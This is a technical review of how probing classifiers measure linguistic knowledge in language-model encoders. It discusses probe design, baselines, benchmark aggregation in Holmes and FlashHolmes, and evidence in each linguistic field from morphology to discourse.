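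Experiments in the same paper support the view that even strong probes measure how extractable information is. Pimentel and colleagues trained deep probes on multilingual BERT in eleven languages, picking the best of 50 for each estimate, and compared the results with fastText, which has one fixed vector per word. For English parts of speech, the remaining uncertainty was 0.23 bits with BERT and 0.39 with fastText. But BERT was ahead in only five of the eleven languages, and in Turkish it was behind by 0.13 bits. In theory BERT can't be behind, because its vectors contain all the information in the word's identity. It fell behind because the probes were imperfect and had limited training data. For dependency labels, which rely more on context, BERT was ahead in every language, but by at most 12% of the total uncertainty.

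Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks. Giving each word one fixed random tag removes the ambiguity of words such as "love", which can be a noun or a verb. The ideal learner for such a task is a look-up table, so high selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although people learn vocabulary partly by memorising it. They propose keeping the real labels and degrading the representation instead, for example by replacing each contextual vector with a fixed one for the word. *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) concludes, from theory and experiments, that controlling the labels and controlling the representations are equivalent if the control is random.

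### How many examples a probe needs

The number of training examples affects every one of these measures. *On the data requirements of probing* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to choose it when comparing two encoders or two probes. The tester runs a small pilot study and notes the difference between the two scores. A formula from learning theory then gives the number of training examples at which each score should be within half that difference of its best possible value. If the pilot shows no clear difference, Zhu and colleagues advise against using the formula, since more data won't create a difference.

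Their worked example suggests that about 40,000 examples are enough for a margin of 0.05 with vectors of 4,096 numbers. The calculation contains an error. The formula depends on how many different probes are possible, and with 4,097 weights of 32 bits each there are

$$(2^{32})^{4097}$$

of them. Zhu and colleagues use $2^{32} \times 4097$, which is vastly smaller. With the correct count, the formula requires about 73 million examples. For 65,536 examples, it puts the margin at 1.67 instead of the reported 0.039, and a margin above 1 is useless for an accuracy. Formulas of this kind assume the worst case, so real probes need far less data than this, but the 40,000 has no theoretical backing.

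Two parts of the approach still apply. The required number of examples grows with the inverse square of the margin, so detecting a difference half as large takes about four times the data. Zhu and colleagues also check their recommendations by simulation, repeatedly drawing samples of the test data and counting how often a statistical test finds the difference. They aim for it to do so at least 80% of the time.

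The test they use, McNemar's, is easy to apply to two encoders on one dataset. It looks only at the test instances that exactly one of the two probes gets right. Suppose that on 400 BLiMP test sentences, 30 are right only with encoder A and 20 only with encoder B. The statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(30 - 20)^2}{30 + 20} = 2.0,$$

and it needs to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level. A's lead of 2.5 percentage points could easily be luck. Differences of this size on a single BLiMP dataset are therefore weak evidence, and a benchmark has to rely on many datasets pointing the same way.

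### Untrained encoders and fixed word vectors

A simpler check is to compare the probing score with the score for a representation that contains no learned linguistic knowledge. The usual choices are fixed word vectors, which lack context, and an encoder of the same design with random weights, which still mixes information from neighbouring words but without any training.

Baselines with random weights can score almost as well as trained models on some tasks. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with a version whose layers above the word vectors had random weights. On part-of-speech tagging, a linear probe scored 96.3% on the random version, against 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two trained layers. On finding the word that each word depends on, it scored only 79.9% on the random version, against 89.7% on the first trained layer. Voita and Titov also found similar tagging accuracy with random weights,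 but the online code was about 50% longer (294,000 bits, against 192,000 for the first trained layer).

Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, trace much of the random encoders' success to the many test words and phrases that a probe can look up because they also occur in the training data. They examined 17 datasets, removed the test items that could be solved this way, and compared BERT with a randomly initialised copy. These are the accuracies of a linear probe on the remaining items.

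| Dataset | Pre-trained BERT | Random BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech (OntoNotes) | 81.6 | 17.4 |
| Named entities (OntoNotes) | 88.0 | 35.8 |
| Semantic roles (OntoNotes) | 67.8 | 44.5 |
| Whether two words are linked (English Web Treebank) | 66.5 | 62.7 |
| Difficult pronouns | 48.4 | 49.7 |

Before the filtering, the part-of-speech scores were about 97% and 62%, so the gap grew from 34 points to 64. The filter removes 98% of the test words and leaves roughly 4,000, but these are the words on which the probe has to rely on the encoder, and pre-training makes a very large difference there. On the datasets in the last two rows, however, the linear probe gets little or nothing from BERT that it doesn't get from random weights.

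Ray Choudhury and Kalra go on to question whether description length is necessary at all. For a simple probe with $p$ weights and a large number $n$ of examples, a standard approximation puts the cost of the probe at

$$\frac{p}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits. That cost is the same for any two encoders with equally long vectors, so comparing code lengths amounts to comparing how well the probes fit. The argument is reasonable for OntoNotes, with its millions of words. It doesn't carry over to small datasets. For a BLiMP probe with 769 weights and 1,400 examples, the approximation gives about 4,000 bits, nearly three times what it costs to send the labels with no probe at all. On datasets of this size, how quickly the probe learns is informative, and the online code captures it.

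Holmes includes GloVe but lacks an untrained encoder. Adding a randomly initialised BERT to its 59 models would take little compute and would show, for each dataset, how much of BERT's score comes from pre-training.

### Holmes's reliability figures

Waldis and colleagues report three averages over their datasets and conclude that the results are reliable.

| Measure | Average | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
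| Standard deviation across seeds | 0.02 | all models |
| Compression | 1.9 | all models |
| Selectivity | 0.31 | only models with 10 to 200 million parameters |

The deviation of 0.02 means that repeating the same measurement gives nearly the same result. With five seeds, the uncertainty of an average score is about 0.009, so random training effects alone can produce a difference of up to about 0.025 between two encoders on one dataset. Waldis and colleagues contrast the 0.02 with a deviation of 0.07 that other researchers found when they reworded prompts. This makes probing look more stable than it is, because rewording a prompt changes the measurement, while a new seed only repeats it. It would be fairer to compare rewording with a change in how the tester builds the probe's input, such as Nastase and Merlo's switch from the average to the start marker, which moved many scores by far more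 than 0.02.

A compression of 1.9 means that the probes roughly halve the number of bits needed to send the labels. Part of that improvement comes from label frequencies, and the average doesn't show how much. Waldis and colleagues define compression in the text as a plain ratio, which is probably the intended meaning, but the caption of the figure that plots these results marks it as "log".

The selectivity of 0.31 shows that the probes score well above chance on average. Waldis and colleagues left the larger models out of this check to save computation, but it matters most for those models because their wider vectors make the probes larger.

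Their last argument for reliability is that task scores correlate with both compression (rank correlation 0.64) and selectivity (0.65). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three measures are not independent. Selectivity is the task score minus the control score, so if the control score were the same on every dataset, selectivity and the task score would have a correlation of exactly 1. Good predictions raise both compression and the task score. A dataset where a single word, such as "ever", gives away the label will score high on all three.

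## Combining task scores into a ranking

A full run of Holmes trains a probe five times on each of 208 datasets, giving 1,040 test results per model. Waldis and colleagues average these scores to measure how well the probes did, and they rank the models by how often each one beats the others. The two measures can order the models differently.

### Averages over seeds, phenomena and fields

A model's task score on a dataset is its average over the five seeds. Averaging the task scores of all datasets on one phenomenon gives a phenomenon score, and a further average gives a field score. Waldis and colleagues do not say whether a field score averages its phenomenon scores or all its datasets, which affects the result. If a model scores 0.90 on the three morphology datasets about irregular forms and 0.70 on the other 23, its average is 0.72 over datasets but 0.75 over the four phenomena. Similar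 encoders often differ by less than this 0.03 gap.

Averaging task scores mixes macro F1 with Pearson correlation, and combines datasets with very different chance levels. The mean winning rate avoids this by comparing models only within each dataset.

### The mean winning rate

Take $M$ models and $D$ datasets, and let $s_d(m)$ be the task score of model $m$ on dataset $d$. The mean winning rate is

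$$\text{mwr}(m) = \frac{100}{D\,(M-1)} \sum_{d=1}^{D}\ \sum_{m' \neq m} \mathbb{1}\big[s_d(m) > s_d(m')\big],$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. With 59 models and 208 datasets, each model takes part in 58 × 208 = 12,064 comparisons. A tie counts as a win for neither side.

The winning rate depends only on the order of the models on each dataset. If there are no ties, the model in place $r$ on a dataset beats $M - r$ of its $M - 1$ rivals, so the winning rate is the model's average place on a different scale. A winning rate of 75% among 59 models, for example, corresponds to an average place of 15.5. The winning rate is a variant of the Borda count, a voting method that gives candidates points for their place on each ballot.

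Here is a small example with three models.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Dataset 3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.39 |
| Mean score | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Mean winning rate | 83% | 67% | 0% |

A wins five of its six comparisons and B wins four, so A has the higher winning rate. B has the higher mean, because it beats A by 0.20 on dataset 3 and loses by 0.01 on each of the other two. A lead of 0.01 on one dataset could easily come from the random seeds, but it counts as much as a lead of 0.20 in the winning rate.

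Adding two weak models, D and E, that each score 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50 puts B ahead on both measures, although the scores of A and B have not changed. A now wins 9 of its 12 comparisons (75%) and B wins 10 (83%). D and E fall between A and B on dataset 3, so B's lead there grows from one place to three. They score below both models on the other two datasets, so A's leads there remain one place each.

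### How the rivals change the ranking

This happened in HELM, a broad benchmark that tests models with prompts and ranks them by mean winning rate. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023) showed in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)* that its top two models, OpenAI's davinci2 and Cohere XXL, swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a weaker model, Cohere Medium. A developer's smaller model tends to have the same strengths as its larger one but be slightly worse at everything, so the larger model wins nearly every comparison with it, while competitors win only some. Perlitz and colleagues expect such effects to be common because developers usually release several sizes.

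Holmes has many such families. Of its 59 models, 37 are decoders, 14 combine an encoder with a decoder, 6 are encoders and 2 are versions of GloVe. Sixteen of the decoders are Pythia models, which come in eight sizes, each trained on two versions of the training text. On each dataset, an encoder such as BERT is therefore compared with 5 other encoders and 16 Pythia models among its 58 comparisons. If one encoder beat another on every dataset and no other model scored between them, their winning rates would differ by only 1.7 points.

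A winning rate is meaningful only for a particular set of models. The project's website, *A Benchmark to Assess the Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, has a leaderboard of more than 50 models, and each new entry can change the winning rates of the old ones. A safer way to compare two encoders is to count the datasets on which each beats the other, because other models cannot affect that count.

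Missing datasets also distort the comparison. In an example from Perlitz and colleagues, one model has winning rates of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 on three datasets, and another has 0.8 on all three. The second model has the higher average, 0.8 to 0.6. If the first model's developers leave out the third dataset, its average rises to 0.9 and it takes the lead.

Grouping datasets before counting wins can also change the ranking. Suppose two models each win two of four datasets. If the benchmark merges the two datasets that the first model wins, the first model has one win out of three and the second has two. (Perlitz and colleagues use this example but say the wrong model benefits.) HELM groups 40 datasets into 16 scenarios. The probability that two top models would switch places under a different choice of datasets was 22% with the grouping and 14% without it. Perlitz and colleagues therefore recommend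 calculating the overall ranking from single datasets and reporting group averages separately. This is a good rule for Holmes too, since some of its phenomena have 20 datasets and others have one.

### Discriminability

Waldis and colleagues also measure how closely the ranking on each dataset matches the overall ranking, and call this discriminability. They use Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that looks at every pair of models. If two rankings put $P$ pairs in the same order and $Q$ pairs in opposite orders, then for $n$ models without ties

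$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

$\tau$ is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed rankings, and about 0 for unrelated rankings. In the three-model example, the winning rate ranks the models A, B, C. Datasets 1 and 2 give the same order, so their discriminability is 1. Dataset 3 ranks them B, A, C, which reverses one of the three pairs, so its discriminability is $\tau$ = (2 − 1) / 3 = 0.33. Discriminability also depends on how the benchmark combines its scores. If the mean score defined the overall ranking instead, dataset 3 would have a discriminability of 1 and the other two 0.33.

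The 59 models form 1,711 pairs, and the share of these pairs that two rankings put in the same order is $(1 + \tau)/2$.

| Rankings compared in Holmes | Average τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Each field with the overall ranking | 0.68 | 84% |
| Each field with the other fields | 0.55 | 77% |
| Discourse with the other fields | 0.44 | 72% |

Each field correlates with the overall ranking partly because it is included in that ranking. Semantics and reasoning, for example, correlate at 0.74 and 0.76 with the overall ranking but at only 0.58 with each other. The lower correlations between fields are a good reason to report the fields separately.

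Waldis and colleagues found low to medium discriminability in all five fields and concluded that no field dominates the ranking. That conclusion also depends on how many datasets each field has, since 75 datasets with medium discriminability affect the ranking more than 19 do. The name "discriminability" is misleading because a dataset that separates models sharply gets a low value if it ranks them in an unusual order. A dataset on which every probe gives the same constant answer also gets a low value, although it doesn't separate the models at all. To distinguish the two cases, a tester has to look at how widely the scores vary.

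### What FlashHolmes removes

The texts in Holmes contain 70 million tokens. Running the full benchmark on a model with 70 billion parameters takes about eight GPU-days, six of them for encoding. FlashHolmes leaves out the 18 licensed datasets and keeps 1/32 of the training examples. According to Waldis and colleagues, this cuts the compute to about 3%, which would be around six GPU-hours.

That figure is hard to square with cutting only the training data. Under Holmes's standard split, the development and test parts make up 30% of a dataset. If FlashHolmes kept them whole, encoding such a dataset would still cost

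$$\frac{0.7}{32} + 0.3 = 0.32,$$

or 32% of the original amount. A total of 3% is plausible only if these parts shrink as well or if the estimate ignores them. Shrinking them by the same factor would leave 12 or 13 test sentences for a BLiMP paradigm, and one changed answer would then move the accuracy by about 8 points. Anyone who uses FlashHolmes should check the size of its test sets before interpreting small differences.

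Most of the omitted datasets appear to be about discourse. Nastase and Merlo's FlashHolmes results include 13 discourse datasets, while Holmes has 28. The difference of 15 equals the combined number of datasets from the Penn Discourse Treebank (eight) and newspaper rhetorical trees (seven), both of which require a licence. Discourse scores from FlashHolmes and Holmes are therefore not comparable. Papers that use FlashHolmes do not always describe its contents clearly. For example, *Linguistic properties and model scale in brain encoding* describes it as having nearly 200 datasets but lists the field counts of the full benchmark, which add up to 208.

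### Rank resolution

The decision to cut examples follows the HELM study by Perlitz and colleagues, which shares two authors with Holmes. Using the results of 37 models, they resampled the datasets or test examples 1,000 times and checked how much the ranking changed. Changing the examples had little effect, and a tenth of them gave nearly the same ranking as the full set. Changing the datasets often altered the ranking, so they advise against dropping datasets to save computation. Even with every example, models in neighbouring places often switched.

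Waldis and colleagues choose how much training data to keep by using rank resolution, a measure from that study. It is the 95% confidence interval for the difference between a model's rank on the reduced benchmark and its rank on the full one. A rank resolution of 1 means that, with 95% probability, the model keeps its place or swaps with a neighbour. The sentence counts in the table are based on the assumption that FlashHolmes applies the same fraction to every dataset, including the 1,400 training sentences of each BLiMP paradigm.

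| Training data kept | Rank resolution | Training sentences per BLiMP paradigm |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | about 0.9 | 700 |
| 1/32 (FlashHolmes) | about 1.5 | 44 |
| 1/512 | about 2.6 | 3 |

The paper calls the value of 1.5 a "rank-correlation" in one place, but this must be a slip, because a correlation cannot exceed 1.

The last row shows that rank resolution reveals little about individual probes. Three sentences are too few to train a useful probe for agreement, and BLiMP supplies 67 of the 208 datasets, yet the ranking moves by fewer than three places. So the broad order of these 59 models is easy to recover, probably from the larger datasets, even when many of the probes have learned almost nothing.

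Cutting training examples also has a different effect from cutting test questions, which Perlitz and colleagues studied using HELM. Using fewer test questions makes a score noisier without raising or lowering it on average. With fewer training examples, the probes get worse, and this can lower one encoder's score more than another's.

### Probes trained on 44 sentences

The vectors of 44 sentences span at most 44 of the 768 dimensions in the smaller BERT's space, so the training data provide no evidence about how the probe should weight the remaining 724 or more. The probe's answers on new sentences then depend partly on chance factors such as its random starting weights and the particular words in the sample.

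The loss of minimal pairs makes this worse. If FlashHolmes picks sentences at random, the 44 will contain about one complete pair for every two paradigms. The other sentences are unpaired, so the acceptable and unacceptable ones also differ in their names, nouns and verbs. The probe has to separate the grammatical contrast from these differences with very few examples. ELECTRA's high morphology score on FlashHolmes suggests that this can still work when an encoder represents the contrast very clearly, but a probe may fail only because the sample was too small.

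OntoNotes, by contrast, would still have about 65,000 tagged training words at 1/32. Applying one fraction to every dataset therefore does the most damage to small datasets, where it saves the least computation. The 88 datasets from BLiMP and Zorro have about 218,000 sentences in total. At roughly ten tokens per sentence, they make up 2.2 million of the 70 million tokens in Holmes, or 3%. FlashHolmes could keep all of these datasets whole and still need well under a tenth of the full benchmark's computation. Perlitz and colleagues suggest a similar approach for HELM, using more examples for datasets on which models are harder to tell apart.

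### Stable ranks among 59 models and among similar encoders

The rank resolution of 1.5 applies to the models that Waldis and colleagues tested, which range from fixed word vectors to decoders with 70 billion parameters. Their scores are far apart, so moderate errors rarely change the order. Suppose the reduced benchmark adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each model's score. Two models will then swap places about 2% of the time if their true scores differ by 0.03, and about 36% of the time if they differ by 0.005. Perlitz and colleagues warn that ranks become less stable when a benchmark adds many similar models.

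Encoder comparisons usually include similar models. For example, Lequeu and colleagues used FlashHolmes to compare their new encoder design with its rivals, and they tested one rival with vectors of both 720 and 768 numbers.

| Field | New design | Other encoders | Phenomena where the new design scores best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morphology | 0.60 | 0.58 to 0.63 | 1 of 4 |
| Syntax | 0.75 | 0.71 to 0.73 | 14 of 21 |
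| Semantics | 0.46 | 0.43 to 0.45 | 16 of 24 |
| Reasoning | 0.48 | 0.46 to 0.47 | 6 of 10 |
| Discourse | 0.35 | 0.32 to 0.33 | 5 of 6 |

The new design leads in four fields, but only by 0.01 or 0.02. The published rank resolution can't be used to judge whether such small leads are reliable, because it comes from a very different set of models. The number of phenomena on which the new design leads is stronger evidence than the averages. It scores best on 42 of the 65 phenomena, 30 of them without a tie, while an encoder no better than its four rivals would be expected to lead on only about 13.

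A more direct check is to measure the rank resolution of the encoders under comparison by drawing several samples of the training data and seeing whether the encoders keep the same order. This takes little compute for small models. If encoding time grows in proportion to the number of parameters, an encoder with 110 million parameters needs about a quarter of an hour for the texts that take a 70-billion-parameter model six days. There is little reason to cut the training data for encoders of this size, and testers without the licences can run the 190 free datasets in full.

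### Other ways to shrink a benchmark

Perlitz and colleagues also built Flash-HELM, which tests higher-ranked models on more examples. A new model is first ranked on 20 examples. If its rank is clearly low, testing stops, because the difference between places 25 and 40 rarely matters. Otherwise the sample grows to 50, 200, 1,000 and finally the full set. For seven new models, the ranks stayed within the required precision, and computation fell by a factor of up to 200. FlashHolmes uses the rank resolution measure but not this procedure, so it tests weak models and close competitors on the same reduced data.

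*Polyrating* (2024) covers evaluations in which people or language models judge pairs of answers. It estimates ratings for several tasks together instead of counting wins on each task separately, and it corrects for judges' biases. This reduces the cost of human judging by up to 77% for a new task and 41% for a new model. Probing doesn't use judges, so these savings would not carry over directly. But a joint estimate could help with small probing datasets, where scores are noisy and a model's results on related datasets provide extra evidence.

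## What the scores show in each field

In 2024, Waldis and colleagues found that language models encode morphology and syntax more strongly than semantics, reasoning and discourse. In 2025, Nastase and Merlo published FlashHolmes scores for four encoders that follow the same pattern. Part of this gap comes from chance levels, which are much higher in morphology than on discourse datasets with many labels, so a score of 0.35 that is a complete failure in morphology can be a modest success in discourse. Studies of single phenomena give a better idea of what encoders represent in each field.

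### Morphology and syntax

Waldis and colleagues suggest, only as an assumption, that formal phenomena are easier because they depend mostly on neighbouring words. "Man" is a noun and often follows "the", so a model picks up this pattern as it learns to predict words. This explanation is plausible for parts of speech and for agreement between neighbouring words. It is less convincing for questions such as "Which bikes is John fixing?", where the fronted phrase can be far from its verb.

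The broadest evidence comes from a 2026 review by Graichen and colleagues of 337 articles on syntax in language models. Of these, 147 used probes, and 85% of those recovered syntactic information from the representations. The rest had mixed results or found nothing. This is strong evidence that the representations contain some syntactic information, but it gives little indication of how much, because the review sorts the studies into only three outcomes. A probe that narrowly beats its baseline can count the same as one that is nearly perfect. Hewitt and Liang's probe tagged parts of speech only slightly better with the trained model than with one whose weights were mostly random.

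Graichen and colleagues also warn about publication bias and the narrow range of languages and models studied. Researchers are more likely to publish positive findings than negative ones. If studies without a clear success were half as likely to be published, the true success rate behind the published 85% would be about 74%. About 69% of the articles test only English, 91% include it, and most of the results come from BERT and its variants. The narrow range matters little for someone choosing an English encoder from the BERT family, but the 85% may not hold for other languages or newer designs.

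Comparisons of sentence probabilities show clear differences between syntactic phenomena, but the probing studies do not. Graichen and colleagues collected BLiMP results from 25 papers, 11 of which gave scores by category. Guessing on BLiMP gives a score of 50%.

| Phenomenon in BLiMP | Median accuracy |
|---|---|
| All categories of agreement | above 85% |
| Binding (which noun "herself" can refer to, for example) | below 75% |
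| Argument structure, control and raising | below 75% |
| Polarity items, quantifiers | below 75% |
| Island effects | below 75% |

On BLiMP, the best model matched or beat human accuracy in seven of the 11 categories. Several models did as well as people on ellipsis, which is an exception to the general pattern because it depends partly on meaning. However, BLiMP tests only a few cases of ellipsis, and the errors in them may be easy to spot. Outside BLiMP the pattern is similar but less clear. Across 1,557 accuracy scores from 76 studies, agreement and parts of speech were easier than average, while negation, polarity items, argument structure and hierarchical structure were harder. One study supplied 77% of the agreement scores.

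Graichen and colleagues take the mismatch between the two methods as a sign that successful probing does not reliably measure the quality of a model's syntactic representations. Two simpler causes probably contribute. Sorting studies into three outcomes hides differences of degree, and a trained probe can use giveaway words, such as "ever" in BLiMP's polarity items, that do not help in a probability comparison. Agreement datasets lack such words, and encoders do well on them by both methods.

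Probes and preference tests can give very different results for argument structure constructions, which are sentence patterns with a meaning of their own. The pattern in "Ann threw him the ball", for example, implies a transfer. In *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026), linear probes predicted which construction a sentence contained from the vector of one token. Their accuracy was about 25%, which is chance, in the first layer and more than 90% in every layer from the second to the twelfth. Probes on the verb and on the marker at the start of the input did best, often scoring above 95%. In BLiMP, by contrast, models' preferences between good and bad argument structures are only moderately reliable. The two tests measure different abilities, and recognising a pattern is easier than noticing that a verb does not allow it. The chance-level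 result in the first layer is odd, because the verb alone is a good clue to the construction in ordinary text. A first-layer probe on the verb should therefore beat chance unless the corpus balanced the verbs across constructions.

### Semantics

Semantic roles give the clearest positive results. On Ray Choudhury and Kalra's filtered test phrases, a linear probe did clearly better with BERT than with random weights. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) covers a simpler task, in which probes had to name a sentence's subject, verb and object from a single vector for the whole sentence. The task had 77 possible subjects and objects, five verbs and 23,717 training sentences. The probes were nearly perfect for two embedding models and ModernBERT, except that ModernBERT's object probe was weaker. An average of fixed word vectors could not distinguish subject from object,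 at least for nouns that appear in both positions, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" have the same average. The encoder must therefore have marked each noun's role in its vector.

There is much less evidence on other kinds of meaning. When Tenney and colleagues introduced edge probing in 2019, contextual models only modestly outperformed fixed word vectors on the semantic tasks, which included proto-roles. Holmes has datasets on proto-roles, animacy and word sense, but Waldis and colleagues' main results combine them into one semantics average, so an encoder that separates word senses perfectly could still score low.

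In *Language Models Learn Constructional Semantics, Not To Mention Syntax*, Scivetti, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) tested form and meaning separately for four rare expressions: "let alone", "much less", "not to mention" and "never mind". "Let alone" occurs about four times per million tokens in the training text of one recent model. The sentence "I couldn't lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one" implies that the tiny rock is easier to lift than the huge one.

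The study compares model probabilities and uses no probe. For the meaning test, the model sees that sentence followed by "Lifting a tiny rock is easier than lifting a huge one", or by the same sentence with "harder". Any good model prefers "easier" from general knowledge, so Scivetti and colleagues repeat the comparison with "or" in place of "let alone". An item counts as correct if

$$\log\frac{P(\text{easier}\mid\text{let alone})}{P(\text{harder}\mid\text{let alone})} \;>\; \log\frac{P(\text{easier}\mid\text{or})}{P(\text{harder}\mid\text{or})}.$$

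Suppose a model gives "easier" and "harder" probabilities of 0.6 and 0.1 after "let alone", and 0.5 and 0.2 after "or". The ratios are 6 and 2.5, so the model passes. Each expression has 3,500 such items. The form test uses changes that work with an ordinary conjunction but not with these expressions. For example, English allows "I could lift a tiny rock and a huge one" but not "I could lift a tiny rock, let alone a huge one".

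| Encoder | Form (%) | Meaning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, smaller | 84.9 | 49.6 |
| BERT, larger | 69.4 | 49.5 |
| RoBERTa, smaller | 94.9 | 52.6 |
| RoBERTa, larger | 87.7 | 66.9 |
| ModernBERT, smaller | 98.8 | 33.9 |
| ModernBERT, larger | 86.9 | 84.8 |
| Ettin, 68 million parameters | 92.9 | 32.0 |
| Ettin, 150 million | 94.8 | 78.0 |
| Ettin, 400 million | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| Ettin, 1 billion | 91.9 | 71.9 |

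Every encoder scores well above the 50% chance level on form, but both versions of BERT and the smaller RoBERTa score at chance on meaning. The larger ModernBERT and the 400-million-parameter Ettin, from a 2025 family of encoders and matching decoders, do well on both. Scores of 32% and 34% are too far below 50% to be chance over so many items, so in the two models with those scores the expression tends to shift predictions the wrong way. But the items come from only 198 templates, so poor results on a few templates could change a score a lot.

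Scivetti and colleagues also followed three of the models through training. In the model with the most stable results, a decoder with 12 billion parameters, the form score peaked long before the meaning score rose above chance. This agrees with Holmes's general result that form is easier than function, using a method that avoids the problems of probe training and label counts. A small decoder failed on an earlier dataset, but some of that failure may have come from the sentences, which used pairs with no obvious scale, such as "the orange crate, let alone the green crate".

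### Reasoning

Reasoning usually means drawing a new conclusion from what one knows, often in several steps. The reasoning datasets in Holmes rarely require this. Most concern negation and speculation, and the others need at most one step, such as comparing two ages or the typical sizes of two objects. Even with harder questions, Holmes would be a poor test of longer reasoning, because the encoder processes each text once and a linear probe can only read off the resulting representation.

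On five of the everyday-knowledge datasets, Nastase and Merlo's probes did about as well as always giving the same answer. This does not show that encoders lack the knowledge. In Talmor and colleagues' original age comparisons, the larger RoBERTa almost always filled the gap in the sentence correctly without further training. This suggests, though only tentatively because the two studies used different models, that turning the questions into separate true and false statements made them much harder.

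Waldis and colleagues compared Holmes with OpenLLM, a leaderboard that ranks models by their answers to prompts, including school mathematics problems. The reasoning field had the highest rank correlation with the leaderboard, at 0.78, and they infer that models' reasoning abilities are visible in their representations. This is some evidence that the field measures reasoning, but morphology also correlates at 0.65, even though subject-verb agreement does not measure mathematical ability. Larger models tend to do better on both benchmarks, which probably explains much of both correlations. A leaderboard of prompted models is also little guide to encoders such as BERT.

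### Discourse

In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) ran seven discourse tasks on every layer of seven frozen models, four of them encoders. Their probe has a hidden layer, so it is more powerful than Holmes's linear probe. For the tasks that classify pairs of texts, BERT's probe received the vector of the start marker. The table gives BERT's English results. The baseline is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer, or of guessing where all the options are equally likely.

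| Task | Options | Baseline | BERT, best layer | BERT, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the next sentence | 4 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Choose the connective, such as "because" | 15 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| Label two spans as nucleus or satellite | 3 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Name the rhetorical relation between two spans | 18 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Choose the ending of a story | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
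| Restore the order of sentences (rank correlation) | | 0 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

BERT clearly beats the baseline on every task but the last. Its near-perfect score at predicting the next sentence is unsurprising because its pre-training included a version of this task, but RoBERTa reached 0.96 without any such training. None of the seven models scored much above 0.4 at restoring the order of three to seven shuffled sentences, and scores fell as the number of sentences grew. On the seventh task, dividing a text into its basic units, RoBERTa scored 0.92 at its second layer, while BERT never scored above 0.56. "Discourse" includes some quite local tasks, such as finding where a clause ends, which has little to do with following an argument.

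Kurfalı and Östling (2021), in *Probing Multilingual Language Models for Discourse*, tested seven multilingual encoders on five tasks in 22 languages. They fine-tuned all the parameters of each encoder, so these are not probes in the usual sense. They trained on one language, usually English, and tested on that language and on others. The English results give an estimate of how high discourse scores can go. On the 18 groups of rhetorical relations, multilingual BERT reached 66.7% and the best encoder, the larger XLM-RoBERTa, 72.9%. On relations between sentences without a connective, sorted into four types, F1 scores ranged from 53 to 65. In the other languages, performance fell by an average across tasks of 16% for the best encoder and 35% for the worst. Kurfalı and Östling conclude that even modern encoders struggle with relations between sentences.

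The two studies used the same English treebank for rhetorical relations. Koto and colleagues reached 65% with a frozen BERT, close to the 66.7% that Kurfalı and Östling reached with a fine-tuned multilingual BERT. The comparison is rough because the models and test data differ somewhat, but it suggests that BERT's frozen vectors already contain most of what an encoder of this size can contribute to the task.

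Later work has moved mostly to decoders. *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set* (Eichin, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 23 of them on about 224,000 labelled relations in 13 languages. Its probes use the attention weights within and between the two stretches of text instead of the token vectors. An encoder-based system, fine-tuned for the same 17 classes of relation, got 47.9% right. A probe on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters got 49.1%, and the best probe scored about 10 points higher than the encoder-based system. With so many languages and kinds of text in one test, all of these figures are well below the English ones.

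Rhetorical questions, which look like questions but make a point, are hard to detect in an encoder. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) subtracts the average vector of other questions from the average vector of rhetorical questions, then scores each new question by how far it lies in the resulting direction. The result is the chance that a random rhetorical question scores higher than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The larger ModernBERT reached at most 64.8% on one dataset and 69.9% on another, below the decoders in the study. The test used only the start marker's vector, and the paper suggests that the cues may be spread over many tokens instead.

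*Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) avoids some of these difficulties. It trains the same probe on the encoder DeBERTa before and after fine-tuning the model to detect enthymemes (arguments with an unstated premise) in tweets, then compares the scores for each rhetorical feature. The labels, vector length and chance level are the same both times, so a change in score shows whether the new task strengthened or weakened the feature in the representation.

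### Narrative dimensions in BERT

*Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (Bei, Chun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether BERT's vectors distinguish words by their role in a story. ChatGPT labelled 5,088 tokens from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "others", and people corrected the labels. A linear probe on BERT's last layer was right 94% of the time, compared with 47% for a control probe trained on random numbers with the same variance as the real vectors.

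The comparison makes the result look better than it is, because about 70% of the tokens are "others" and a probe that always gives that answer is right 70% of the time. The probe still does well on macro F1, a fairer measure, scoring 0.78 against 0.20 for the control. It is less clear what the probe has found. Pronouns make up 60% of the character tokens and proper nouns another 19%, so a probe that recognises "he" and "Bennet" can label most of them. Bei and colleagues split the tokens at random, which puts the same words in the training and test data. A comparison with random numbers cannot reveal this shortcut because random numbers don't identify words. A baseline that uses fixed word vectors would reveal it, as would the one Bei and colleagues propose for future work, which knows only each word's part of speech.

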